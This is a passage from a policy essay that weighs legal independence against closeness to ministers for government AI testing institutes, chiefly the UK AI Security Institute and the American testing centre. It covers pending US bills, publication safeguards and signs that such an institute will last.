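Instead, the institute has unusually close ties to the prime minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office. Leung then left both full-time posts for personal reasons, and the government said it would appoint a new adviser in due course. Leung's move to vice-chair kept some of the connection, but a link that depends on one person can end quickly, as GDS's link to Maude did.

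On 29 November the institute's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham, and the government published the letter the next day. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were very uncertain, but thought that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

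Civil servants rarely publish a warning of this kind to a prime minister, so the letter is some evidence that the institute can speak openly. It is weaker evidence of independence, because it helped the prime minister make an argument the government already wanted to make. Burnham was about to call for international action on AI and quoted the letter in support. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) went online at 3.14 that afternoon, ten minutes before the letter. A public letter saying that the government's own plans were too weak would have been a much harder test.

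A better sign is that the institute promptly gave an account of its accident in July, which embarrassed both it and the department above it. The institute is also useful to people outside government. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the foreign policy think tank CEPA, describes it as ahead of other countries' efforts and notes its recent testing agreements with four leading developers. A minister who closed the institute would lose access that another British body might take years to rebuild.

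### Bills to put the American centre into law

Congress could give the American centre the legal basis that all these units have lacked. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952; U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the head of NIST to establish a centre within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Todd Young, a Republican, introduced it in February 2026 with one other Republican and two Democrats, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

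The centre would help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. It would evaluate systems using information that is public or that developers volunteer, support red-teaming, work with foreign partners and produce resources for agencies that want to run their own tests. So the bill would secure the centre's existence without giving it a right to access any model.

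The bill also shows a drawback of writing an institute into law. It lists 17 functions, some of which have little to do with testing frontier models. For example, the centre would have to keep a list of high-priority occupations for AI training and examine how the government might use AI against fraud. A staff of a few dozen could spend a lot of time on such duties. The bill would also fix the centre's name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name the administration dropped a few months later.

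The House bill that a committee advanced in June would do something similar and authorise money for it. Neither had become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so supporters have about a month to pass one on its own or attach it to a larger bill.

Even if the bill passed, it would only partly protect the centre. Federal law requires the National Science Foundation to have a National Science Board, according to AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026). In April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 of the board's members, according to one of them, quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026). The board still existed in law but had no members. A testing centre established by law could likewise keep its name and mission but have no director.

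### Legal independence or closeness to power?

The best case for legal independence is that a tester sometimes has to report things its government would prefer not to hear. A finding that a leading American model is unsafe could hurt a company the White House is trying to help. A director who can be fired at any time is safest saying nothing, and nobody outside the institute would know. The head of the Government Accountability Office, by contrast, serves a single 15-year term and only Congress can remove him or her, which makes it much easier to publish a blunt account of a project like HealthCare.gov.

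The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, is a smaller example. An act of Parliament established it, and ministers need the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss its chair. The Treasury still funds it and works closely with it, so a body can have legal protection and stay close to the people who use its work.

Being close to ministers also has advantages. When UK AISI lost early access to American models in September 2026, ministers got it back by talking to the developers and the White House. A fully independent institute would have had to ask ministers for that help, and they might have had less reason to give it. GDS could stop bad contracts because Maude backed it against other departments. An adviser who sees the prime minister every week can explain what a test result means before officials settle a policy.

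The unit risks losing this influence when its patron leaves. The influence may also not be worth much in Washington at the moment. The White House's own AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). If the testing centre moved closer to a body like that, it would be relying on something as easy to abolish as the centre itself.

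In its first years, a testing institute probably needs closeness to political leaders more than legal protection, because it has to get money, staff and models quickly. Legal protection probably becomes more important once the institute has results that somebody might want to hide. UK AISI has reached that second stage. The American centre needs both and has little of either, since its contact with the White House so far seems to have brought more control than support.

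The most valuable protection would cover only publication. A law could require the institute to publish at least a summary of each completed evaluation within, say, 60 days. A minister could delay a summary for security reasons, but would have to sign the order and tell a committee of legislators. The institute would stay inside government, where it can see secret material and talk to ministers, but it would be much harder to suppress a result quietly. A government could still discourage staff from running a test, so the committee would also need a list of the tests that staff had planned and dropped.

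### What would show that an institute will last

Budgets and speeches are weak evidence, because a government can reverse either within a year. These events would be more convincing:

- CAISSI publishes a critical assessment of a named American model, and its director keeps the job.
- UK AISI publishes a finding that contradicts the policy of the government in office.
- A director serves a full term that spans a change of party.
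- Departments pay for an institute's tests out of their own budgets, or change a decision because of one.
- A legislature passes a founding law and then provides the money the law authorises.

The first is the most useful for the American centre, and it could happen at any time. Britain's hardest test will probably come after the next general election, due by August 2029, especially if the winner had no part in founding the institute. The United States will have a new president in January of the same year. By then UK AISI will be more than five years old, still younger than 18F was when it closed.
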